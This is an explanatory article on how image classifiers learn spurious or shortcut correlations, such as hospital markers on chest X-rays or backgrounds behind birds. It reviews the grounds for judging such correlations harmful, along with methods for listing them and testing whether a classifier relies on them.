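# Telling harmful from benign correlations in image classifiers, and who decides

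## What image classifiers learn, and when a learned correlation counts as harmful

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel", "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Hospitals use classifiers to flag X-rays for a doctor's attention, phone makers use them to sort photographs, and banks use them to check that a live face is in front of the camera. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers supply many labelled pictures instead of writing rules for recognising a cow, and an automatic procedure finds whatever in the pictures correlates with the labels. Some of these correlations have little to do with cows. Such a correlation may be harmless, or it may produce wrong or unfair results, and developers can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

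### How training selects features

Training starts from a collection of images, each with its correct label. The network passes the pixel values of an image through layers of arithmetic and ends with a probability for every label on the list. Millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, govern that arithmetic. A loss function then measures how far the probabilities fall short of the labels. The usual choice, cross-entropy, takes the probability p that the network gave to the correct label and averages its negative logarithm over all N training images:

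L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. An image adds about 0.01 to the sum if its correct label got a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if that probability was 0.01. The training software computes how a small change in each parameter would change L, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over many passes through the collection.

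The formula contains only images and labels. No term in it refers to the part of the image that the probability came from, so if grass helps to predict "cow", training strengthens the response to grass. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a widely used test case, in which a network has to separate land birds from water birds without being told what makes a bird a water bird. Although the network could rely on the bird alone, it often relies on the water behind it instead, because a large patch of blue is easier to pick up than the shape of a bill, or because the wanted features are noisier than the unwanted ones. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simpler class of models, that relying on such a background can improve performance on new data of the same kind as the training data.

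That last result explains why the standard check misses the problem. Developers split their images at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contain the same correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position. It could have classified the original images by at least three rules, using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on more images with the same arrangement can't show which rule the network learned.

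### Learned, spurious, shortcut

A learned correlation is a regular link between a visual feature and a label, which a classifier has picked up from its training data. The term does not imply that the link is harmful. It applies whether a classifier links the label "cow" to grass or to the outline of an udder.

Spurious correlation is a harder term because statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it differently. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, meaning that changing one quantity would not change the other. Some spurious correlations are accidents of a small sample and disappear with more data, but others are stable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and night-time brightness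 are therefore correlated, although changing the tides would not change the brightness. This correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable enough that someone might forecast tides fairly well from a light meter.

In machine learning, a "spurious" correlation often means any link that the developer did not want the model to use. *Navigating Shortcuts* formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to an input feature that is not relevant to the task. Such correlations can come from the world, since water birds do spend more time on water, or from how someone collected the data, as when one photographer signed all the water-bird pictures. The definition depends on the task, so if a developer wanted to sort birds by the habitat in the picture, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious.

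A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because of an unintended correlation and fails when that correlation no longer holds. Classifying stars and moons by their position is an example. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people mostly agree about stars and moons.

None of these terms settles whether a correlation is bad, because that depends on how the classifier is used. A phone album that finds cows by the grass around them causes its owner little trouble, but a camera that warns drivers about cattle has to detect a cow on asphalt. For a stated task and setting, a learned correlation is benign when someone has judged its use acceptable, and harmful when someone has judged its use unacceptable because of the errors or social effects it causes.

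### Four grounds for calling a correlation bad

Bell and Wang reviewed the literature to find out how researchers justify that judgement. They searched Semantic Scholar for papers on "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", which returned 713 results. After removing irrelevant and low-quality papers and adding some frequently cited works from the bibliographies, they had 287. Only 12 of these (4%) defined spuriousness in causal terms. The rest, where they gave a reason, relied on one or more of four others: the correlation fails to generalise to new data (126 papers, 44%), it is irrelevant to the task (104, 36%), it does social harm (80, 28%), or a human would not use it (53, 18%). The counts depend on Bell and Wang's own coding of the texts. They describe how researchers in one field justify their judgements in print, which is quite different from how a hospital or a bank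 decides.

The near absence of causal definitions is understandable. Nobody can intervene on the things in a training set, and inferring causes from photographs alone is very hard. The tide example also suggests that a causal test would reject useful correlations along with harmful ones. But Bell and Wang find a gap in each of the alternatives too.

The most popular criterion is generalisation, which requires a model to use correlations that hold beyond the training data. Any correlation fails in some conceivable set of images, so requiring it to hold everywhere would make every correlation spurious. Researchers therefore ask for robustness to "natural" changes or "real-world" conditions, but seldom say which changes or conditions they mean. A correlation might hold for images from another city but fail for images from another continent. Once somebody specifies where the classifier has to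 work, testing can largely settle whether the correlation holds there.

Relevance is harder to define. Computer vision researchers commonly assume that the object in the foreground is relevant and the background is not. One team called flowers spurious for recognising insects in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, because a flower is not part of an insect. Bell and Wang respond with ImageNet's pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish. Their example shows an angler holding up the catch, and the photographer would probably have said that the picture was of a person. By the usual reasoning, however, only the fish's pixels count as relevant, because ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories includes "tench" and "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person".

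The appeal to human judgement usually concerns texture. Networks tend to identify an animal by its fur or skin, while people use its outline, and several papers treat this difference as a fault in itself. But nobody has a complete account of how people see. Most psychological studies recruit from Western, educated, rich societies, and some findings about visual perception change substantially elsewhere. Developers of medical systems also often hope to outperform doctors, which is hard to reconcile with forbidding those systems from using features that doctors don't see. Geirhos and colleagues, whom Bell and Wang quote as an example of the appeal to human judgement, concede the same point about medical and safety-critical uses.

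Researchers who judge correlations by social harm, the criterion that seems closest to public concerns, mean different things by it. Some object to any use of a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or race that law or ethics treats with special care. Others object only when the use has bad consequences. These views lead to different judgments about hair-colour classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Such classifiers tend to use gender as a clue. Under the stricter view that is already wrong, but Bell and Wang doubt that it does much to demean anyone. They also describe an image generator that draws nurses as women and chief executives as men. Both patterns match the present workforce, but a critic could still fairly say that the generator reinforces a stereotype. Judging whether it is harmful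 requires deciding whether a model should depict the world as it is or as it might become, and ordinary people also disagree about such associations.

### One X-ray marker under all four grounds

The grounds for calling a correlation harmful matter because different grounds can lead to different repairs, as a 2018 case shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained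 on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from both sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images.

The hospital was thus a strong clue, and it could be identified from the images. A second network that the researchers trained to name the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. A heatmap of the regions this network relied on highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The token often looked different from site to site. The heatmap came from the hospital-naming network, although the token became famous as something a pneumonia detector had learned to read, and Bell and Wang describe it that way. Zech and colleagues showed that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a clue whenever it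 was informative.

To show this, they resampled the data into five training sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
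| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease in the training set, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. But every network trained on an unbalanced set scored worse on the Indiana images than the one trained on the balanced set. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough, but the pattern is consistent.

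Someone who objects to the token because it fails to generalise can use the remedy in the middle row, which is to balance the disease rates across hospitals and then test at a hospital that contributed no training data. The token can stay in the image because it no longer predicts disease. Balancing lowers the headline score from 0.899 on the most lopsided set to 0.739.

Someone who objects that the token is irrelevant will want to remove it. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a newer chest X-ray classifier, lists the usual methods: cropping the image to the lungs, or confining the model to anatomically plausible regions. Cropping would probably not have worked in this case, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners or image compression may have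 left traces almost everywhere. Such traces remain in the data researchers use today. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Rafferty and Rajan trained a network that could tell four large public X-ray collections apart almost perfectly.

Relying on the metal token also counts as harmful by the human-likeness standard, because no radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from it. The corresponding remedy is to bring the network's evidence closer to the doctor's. Doctors combine the X-ray with the patient's history and symptoms, none of which this network received. The information the token carries is partly legitimate by this standard, since a doctor who knows that a patient comes from a ward full of pneumonia may reasonably give that some weight.

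A classifier's errors can also harm patients. Rafferty and Rajan point out that a missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, that a false alarm may lead to needless antibiotics, and that an AUC does not distinguish between them. A hospital could start by measuring both kinds of error on its own patients and use the model nowhere else. Even then, the model could rely on differences between departments instead of signs of disease. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

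Another X-ray correlation shows that a pattern can hold across hospitals and still be harmful. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, so a network that detects drains may pass tests at many hospitals. It would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis do not have a drain yet. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite earlier work in which a network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own experiment with MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and medical reports, the gap was much smaller, at 0.840 against 0.812. They are rightly cautious about this result, since three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

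### Three kinds of harm

Classifiers used on images of people can cause harms other than the wrong diagnoses discussed so far. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, sorts the harms of automated systems into five categories. It found strong agreement in the machine-learning literature on the names and definitions of three of them. These three cover most of the harm that a learned correlation in an image classifier can cause.

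The simplest harm is that the classifier makes more errors for some people than for others, which the review calls a quality-of-service harm. A correlation that holds for most training images can raise average accuracy but fail for a minority. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that overall accuracy can stay high while accuracy for certain groups is unacceptable. The X-ray classifiers that Rafferty and Rajan tested did worse for age and sex groups that were scarce in the data. Unequal error rates do not prove that a learned correlation is at fault, since too few examples or poor labels can also cause them.

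Demeaning depiction is different because a single output can do the harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that attach descriptive tags to photographs. In the best-known failure, Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Neither the tag nor the picture was objectionable alone, but pairing them repeated a dehumanising comparison with a long history. A less obvious example is the tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes. Each of these counts as one error among thousands in an accuracy table, but Katzman and colleagues regard it as harming the standing of the whole group, including members who never appear in any photograph.

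Fixing one harm of this kind can also cause another. Deleting every tag that refers to a group's clothing or rituals prevents insulting mistakes, but it also removes the group from the descriptions. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media platform might accept that loss, while developers who describe images for blind users might prefer to risk some wrong tags.

In other cases the person loses a service or an opportunity, which the literature calls an allocative harm. Banks and border agencies increasingly use cameras to verify people's identities. Face Equality International's *FEI 2024 survey results* describe what happened to people with facial differences, such as scars or conditions that affect the shape of the face. One respondent could not open an account because the app "would not approve that I was human". Others were locked out of accounts they already had. According to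 Face Equality International, when respondents tried to use banking apps, the technology never worked for 14% of them and worked every time for only 21%. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to identity checks that require blinking.

These accounts show what people lost more clearly than they show the cause. A classifier that expects two symmetrical eyes relies on a learned correlation, but an app that demands a blink from someone who cannot blink has a badly chosen rule, which retraining the classifier would not fix. The categories also overlap, since the bank customer faces a higher error rate and is excluded as a result. Che gives an example of how that error rate can go unnoticed. One commercial face check was certified with a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory, and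 the certificate has no separate figure for people with facial differences.

### The questions a review has to answer

Arguments about a suspicious correlation often mix several questions. These are easier to work through in order, because each assumes an answer to the one before.

1. Is the correlation there? Someone has to establish that the feature and the label go together in the training images, as the hospital and pneumonia did.
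2. Does the classifier use it? Reliance means that the output changes when the feature changes and all else stays the same. The heatmap of the hospital-naming network showed that the token was available as a clue, which is weaker than showing that a pneumonia network depended on it.
3. What does the use cause, and for whom? The answer may be more errors for some people, a demeaning output, the loss of a service, or nothing anyone would notice. Some researchers skip this step and call a feature harmful if it can trigger a label by itself.
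4. Is that acceptable for this task in this setting? Here the four grounds come in, and whoever answers should say which of them the objection rests on, since balancing the data, cropping the image, consulting a radiologist and restricting the model's use solve different problems.
5. Who says so? The developer, a doctor, a regulator and the person in front of the camera may accept the same facts about a classifier and still give different answers to the fourth question.

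## Listing the correlations a classifier may have learned

Someone has to think of a feature before anyone can check whether a classifier relies on it. Grass behind a cow is easy to think of, but Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted X-rays at Mount Sinai only by looking through the images, which isn't practical with a million photographs.

The easiest substitute is a dataset's own annotations. CelebA records 40 attributes for every face, so a short program can count how often each of the others occurs with blond hair, but it can't find correlations with anything the annotators didn't record. Researchers have tried to overcome this limit with image captions, the classifier's mistakes, candidates generated by a language model, and experiments on the classifier itself. Developers can also look for failures themselves with interactive tools. The resulting lists differ in how many of their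 correlations matter and in which ones they miss.

### Counting what captions mention together

A caption may mention anything its writer noticed, even if the dataset has no label for it. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called Common Sense Bias Discovery, which lists correlations from a collection of captioned images without using a classifier.

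1. A language-processing program cuts every caption into noun phrases. "The girl has a big smile" yields "the girl" and "a big smile".
2. A second program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each phrase into 512 numbers, chosen so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering procedure starts with every phrase on its own and keeps merging the closest groups, until any further merger would join phrases that lie more than a set distance apart. "Beaming smile" and "wide smile" end up together. Each group then counts as one feature.
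4. For every image, the software records a 1 if the caption mentions the feature and a 0 if it doesn't. It then calculates how strongly each pair of features goes together, using the phi coefficient.
5. A person reads the pairs, sorted by phi, and picks out those that could damage the task at hand.

Software can then reweight the training images to weaken the chosen correlations.

The phi coefficient measures the association between two yes-or-no properties. Take 1,000 images, with "cow" as the label and grass as the feature:

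| | Grass | No grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| No cow | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If cows and grass were unrelated, about 60 images would show both (20% of the 300 grassy ones), but 150 do. Phi turns this excess into a number between −1 and 1:

φ = (n₁₁ · n₀₀ − n₁₀ · n₀₁) / √(cow total · no-cow total · grass total · no-grass total)

Here n₁₁ counts the images with both a cow and grass, n₀₀ those with neither, n₁₀ those with only a cow, and n₀₁ those with only grass. The numerator is 150 × 650 − 50 × 150 = 90,000. The denominator is √(200 × 800 × 300 × 700), or about 183,300, so φ is about 0.49. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the two always appear together.

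Phi also depends on how common the two things are, which matters for a ranked list. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 photographs contain a kite and 500 contain people. Even if every photograph with a kite also contained people, phi would be only 0.14. The pattern is similar in MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which about 2% of the images contain a kite. People appear in 92.4% of the kite pictures, yet Zhang and colleagues measured a phi of just 0.102 between kites and people.

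So the troublesome correlations are not at the top of the list. *Common-Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, prints the full lists, down to a cut-off phi of about 0.05. Bathroom and toilet score 0.423, visible teeth and a smile 0.257, and cat and couch 0.0615. Zhang and colleagues called teeth and smile benign, along with waves and ocean, because one naturally comes with the other. They called cat and couch spurious, along with kite and people, because a cat is still a cat when there is no couch. Phi can't distinguish benign correlations from spurious ones, so the fifth step needs a person.

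To test whether the suspicious pairs affected classifiers, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary ones and compared their average accuracy with their worst-group accuracy. Each group is a combination of label and feature, such as "cat, no couch", and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy. A cat classifier scored 93.5% on average and 84.9% in its worst group. A classifier for receding hairlines was right only 18.6% of the time in its worst group, faces with dark hair, and over 99% of the time when the hair was grey. For kites and people, the average was 96.3% and the worst-group figure 93.7%. A gap that small is weak evidence that a correlation is spurious, since some group always has the lowest accuracy. The published results cover twelve pairs that the researchers selected, while the CelebA list alone has 40 and the MS-COCO list well over a hundred. Nobody tested the rest, so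 we don't know what share of the listed pairs affects classifiers.

The captions limit the method more, because captioners often leave out things that are plainly in the picture. Zhang and colleagues took 20 features at random and compared the images whose captions mentioned them with the images that had the corresponding label. The correlation was 0.545 (95% confidence interval 0.153 to 0.937). When they compared the associations between features instead, captions and labels agreed better, at 0.781 (0.417 to 1.0), though both intervals are very wide. Some of the omissions presumably average out over a large collection.

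Averaging doesn't help with features that captioners never mention. The captions supplied with CelebA describe bangs, glasses, beards, smiles and age, and indicate gender through words like "the lady". They omit hair colour, so a list made from them can't include the dataset's best-known correlation, between blond hair and women. Captions written by a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words, did add features such as grey hair. A very large clustering distance also hid the link between men and glasses by merging "man" and "woman" into a single "people" feature. Because the method only checks pairs, it would miss a correlation that appears only when three features are considered together.

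### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

One way to shorten a long list of harmless pairs is to look only at images the classifier gets wrong, because a shortcut causes errors wherever its correlation doesn't hold. Kim, Mo and colleagues do this with Bias-to-Text, which they present in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. It needs the classifier and a set of labelled images. A captioning model describes the misclassified images of each class, and a keyword extractor collects the terms that stand out in the captions.

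Many of these keywords are useless, such as "bird", which turns up in descriptions of misclassified birds. Kim and colleagues therefore score each keyword with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. The score is the keyword's average fit to the misclassified images minus its average fit to the correctly classified ones. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.17. The classifier had learned to associate waterbirds with water, so it tended to misclassify waterbirds pictured among trees.

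The main supporting figure is a correlation of −0.95, for the waterbird class, between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities are calculated from the same CLIP similarities, compared across the same right and wrong answers, so a strong correlation was almost certain.

In ImageNet, the keyword "flower" came up for ants that the classifier took for bees. One caption read "a yellow flower with a black head", which missed the ant but still mentioned the flower that had misled the classifier. In Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from countries with different incomes, "cave" came up for wardrobes in dark rooms and "fire" for traditional stoves. Other keywords did not reflect a learned correlation. For example, "bee" appeared among the errors for "fly" because someone had labelled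 pictures of bees as flies. A person therefore has to sort the error list too, and Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to users.

The list depends partly on the captioning model. Five different models all produced "man" for misclassified blond people and "forest" for waterbirds, but only one produced "rainforest". Kim and colleagues warn that such models may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

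*FACTS* ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice"), by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, addresses another gap. A large network can memorise the few training images that break a correlation, so they never show up as errors. FACTS therefore starts by making the network rely more on the correlation. It trains the network under a heavy penalty on large parameters, which limits it to simple rules, and the simplest rule is often to use the correlation. The network then confidently misclassifies images that break the correlation. A clustering procedure uses the biased network's outputs and the images' CLIP representations to sort each class into slices, which are sets of images that share some trait. The user sees ten typical images from each of the least accurate slices.

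On pictures of birds from a dataset in which birds usually appeared on grass, this produced slices of birds on water (21% accuracy) and birds at sunset (22%). It also produced a slice of birds on grass (100%), which a user can discard.

Yenamandra and colleagues scored FACTS by Precision@10. For each slice known to break a correlation, they took the best-matching slice the method produced and measured what share of its ten typical images belonged to the known slice. FACTS scored 1.0 on Waterbirds, the test case with water birds and land birds, and 0.9 on CelebA, matching an older method called Domino. On the harder NICO++ data, with five correlation-breaking slices to find in each of six classes, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27.

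A user with limited time needs a measure other than Precision@10, which does not penalize slices that match no known exception. FACTS produced 36 slices per class, or 216 candidates for 30 known exceptions. *GH-ESD* (2025), which introduces a method for finding such slices in tasks like object detection, also notes that Precision@k scores the images in a slice, not whether the proposed explanation is right. Sorting the FACTS slices by accuracy put nearly all the relevant ones first, but the best-matching slices contained on average only 34% of the images they should have.

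A newer method, *CB-SLICE* (2026), clusters only the misclassified images. It recovered known biases better than its competitors did and also found previously unlisted failures. It works only on classifiers built to base their decisions on named concepts, which rules out most classifiers in use.

Starting from mistakes misses correlations that cause no errors, and better clustering won't fix this. If every aeroplane in the data is in the sky, there is no exception to reveal that a classifier relies on the sky. Harmful correlations can be missed in the same way, since a hair-colour classifier that uses gender and happens to be right produces no misclassified images to examine.

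### Starting from a description of the task

Someone who downloads a classifier from the internet often has no labelled images to test it on. *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues) describes a procedure that needs only the classifier and a written description of its task. A language model reads the description and proposes attributes that might matter for each class. Its suggestions for "birdhouse" included shape (rectangular, cylindrical, spherical) and surroundings (in a garden, near a door, near a window). The model then writes a caption for each combination of class and value, and a search tool fetches 20 matching images from the web or a large image collection. The score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on those images minus its average accuracy on the other values of the same attribute, and it was low for spherical birdhouses.

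Guimard and colleagues then checked how much of the resulting list was correct, which few others have done. They compared it with the annotations of CelebA and of ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet with 16 labelled factors such as object orientation. They counted an attribute as a known bias if its presence or absence changed the classifier's accuracy by more than five percentage points. They also evaluated Bias-to-Text the same way.

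| | Known biases found | Found, but in the wrong direction | Share of the list that was a known bias, in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| CelebA, Classifier-to-Bias | 12.3% | 6.9% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet-X, Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet-X, Classifier-to-Bias | 7.8% | 8.5% | 2.6% |

The Classifier-to-Bias rows use images from a web search. The ImageNet-X rows are for the network ResNet-50, and three other networks gave similar results.

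These percentages are low partly because a proposal counted as a match only if its wording was close enough to an annotation. ImageNet-X labels broad factors such as shape but has no entry for "spherical", so a correct finding about spherical birdhouses can count as a miss. Guimard and colleagues therefore treat an unmatched proposal as undecided, and the last column is better read as a minimum.

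Errors about the direction of a bias are harder to excuse. On ImageNet-X, Classifier-to-Bias reported about as many known biases backwards as correctly, so a user told that a classifier does worse on some type of image could not tell whether it actually does better. Guimard and colleagues blame noisy image searches and loose proposals. When they used CLIP to search CelebA for faces with combinations of attributes, recall was just above 40% even among the closest matches. In a comparison based on 20 images, a photograph that doesn't match its caption can easily change the result.

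### Probing a model from outside

Many commercial classifiers run on their owner's servers and return only probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for whatever raises one of those probabilities. An image generator starts by drawing a text such as "a picture of a random object", and the classifier returns the probability of the class under study. The software compares this probability with a running average of earlier scores to see whether the last change helped, and with a target value to set the size of the next change. One language model then suggests an edit, and another rewrites the text in at most 20 words. The loop stops when the classifier has recognised the class in ten images in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round takes 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so one class can take about four hours.

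The software also tests each word of the successful texts on its own and keeps the five highest-scoring words. ResNet-50's "snorkel" class responded more to water, waves and sea animals than to the snorkel. A second type of network recognised "space bar" in scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible.

Carnemolla and colleagues looked for correlations that affect only some images by giving the search a hint such as "a picture of a bird" and having a vision-language model describe the images that scored highly. This produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. They then used these words to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after ordinary training.

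These figures show that the list included the one large correlation already known to exist, but not what else was on it or whether the other entries were correct. The retraining also needed the training images, which a customer of a closed service does not have. The image generator has correlations of its own, and if it puts most snorkels in the sea, the search will have trouble separating snorkels from the sea.

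Carnemolla and colleagues describe how the search clearly failed on the howler monkey. ImageNet's pictures of this animal are full of dense foliage, and the classifier seems to depend on combinations of texture and shape that are hard to put into words. The search can only find what a short English sentence can describe, and it went back and forth without settling on an answer.

SAIA, an agent from MIT and its partners, goes further by designing its own experiments. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) connect a language model to the classifier and to tools that generate, edit and describe images. Given a class, SAIA lists possible dependencies and runs small tests, for instance by changing the colour of a suit in a photograph and checking the score. Once it has an explanation, a separate language model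 writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the explanation is right and ten that should score low. If the two sets don't separate clearly enough, SAIA starts again, using the results. In one run it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears in "educational settings", then found that the high scores came from pictures of children playing with them. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about three dollars.

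To check SAIA's answers, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known faults of 18 types. Each combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when a condition isn't met. For example, one bird detector responds weakly unless the bird is on a beach. A language model compared SAIA's descriptions of the faults with those from three simpler methods. When the fault was strong, it preferred SAIA's in 59% to 62% of cases, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no difference. SAIA did worse on faults that ran against the usual pattern, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons on men, probably because the expectations of SAIA's language model influenced which hypotheses it tried.

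SAIA also examined ten further classifiers, each with two dependencies. Five needed both conditions at once, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both in 80% of cases. For the other five, either condition was enough, and SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after confirming the first. With so few classifiers, these figures are rough, but real networks use many alternative clues, so anyone listing correlations can easily miss a second one after confirming the first.

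SAIA also found that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a detector tested here for use in self-driving cars, depends on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding should cause concern, but Li and colleagues leave that judgment to the people who deploy the model, since the agent is meant to reveal dependencies, not to assess harm.

### What never reaches the list

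| Method | What it needs | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Bias Discovery | Captioned training images | Anything captioners don't mention |
| Bias-to-Text | The classifier, labelled images | Correlations that cause no errors in those images |
| FACTS | Labelled training images, and the means to train a network on them | Correlations without exceptions in the data |
| Classifier-to-Bias | The classifier, a description of its task | Ideas the language model doesn't have, images the search can't find |
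| UNBOX | Output probabilities | Features that are hard to put into words |
| SAIA | Output scores, image tools | A second clue that works as well as the first |

No common test covers all six methods. Only Guimard and colleagues counted how much of a whole list matched known biases. Their best result was about one entry in seven, on CelebA, and that figure depends on which attributes had been annotated. The other methods' high scores mostly come from Waterbirds and CelebA, where the researchers knew the correlation beforehand and there was essentially only one to find. A developer should expect to discard most of a list, and shouldn't assume that a classifier ignores a feature because the list omits it.

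Nearly all of these methods use words at some point. An alternative is to read candidates directly from the network. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) cut images into patches and split the network's internal responses to them into about ten recurring patterns per class. For each misclassified image, they then calculate how those responses would have to change to correct the answer. They flag a pattern if the correction regularly adds it to missed cases and removes it from false alarms. On Waterbirds, the flagged patterns were mostly backgrounds. On CelebA, where the expected problem was gender, the flagged patterns correlated with it only weakly (0.163 on average, and never above 0.4). Yet suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy, so the network was using something that the annotation "male" doesn't capture, and a person still has to look at the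 patches to identify it.

That last step can be the hardest. In Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, scanner and compression traces probably helped the classifier identify the hospital. No radiology report mentions those traces. A language model might suggest the metal token, but it would be hard to find images to test the other cues. FACTS or Vitry and colleagues' method could perhaps group the pneumonia cases from the hospital that had few of them, but a reviewer wouldn't be able to see what those X-rays have in common.

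## Testing whether the classifier relies on a correlation and whom that affects

A listed correlation may exist in the photographs without affecting the classifier's answers. Researchers and developers easily confuse three findings, each of which has its own test.

| Finding | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The data contain the correlation | Count how often the feature and the label occur together |
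| The network encodes the feature | Train a simple program to recover the feature from the network's internal numbers |
| The network relies on the feature | Change the feature, keep everything else, and see whether the output changes |

A network can encode grass without using it to recognise cows. Much of the evidence on this difference comes from medical imaging, where hospitals often record patients' age, sex and race. Encoding became a particular worry in that field in 2022.

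### Reading race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists had widely believed that nobody could do this. The researchers also tested the networks on images from other sources. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

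They then looked for the clue the networks were using and didn't find it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and build together reached 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray usually worked almost as well as the whole image, so cropping won't remove the signal. The networks still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

How well a network predicts demographics may depend on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted age and sex well. They predicted race less accurately, and apparently did so through other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

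Gichoya and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease also learns information about race, which training a separate network to predict race can't show. They froze all the disease detector's layers except the last and trained a new last layer to predict race. This worked even when race and disease were only weakly correlated, and they concluded that such detectors risk using race in their diagnoses. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin disease also encode demographic attributes, and argues that this leads to unequal performance.

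### Why a readable attribute may go unused

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why replacing a disease detector's last layer can't establish that the detector relies on a correlation. The new layer learns its own way of combining the network's internal numbers, which may be completely different from the detector's.

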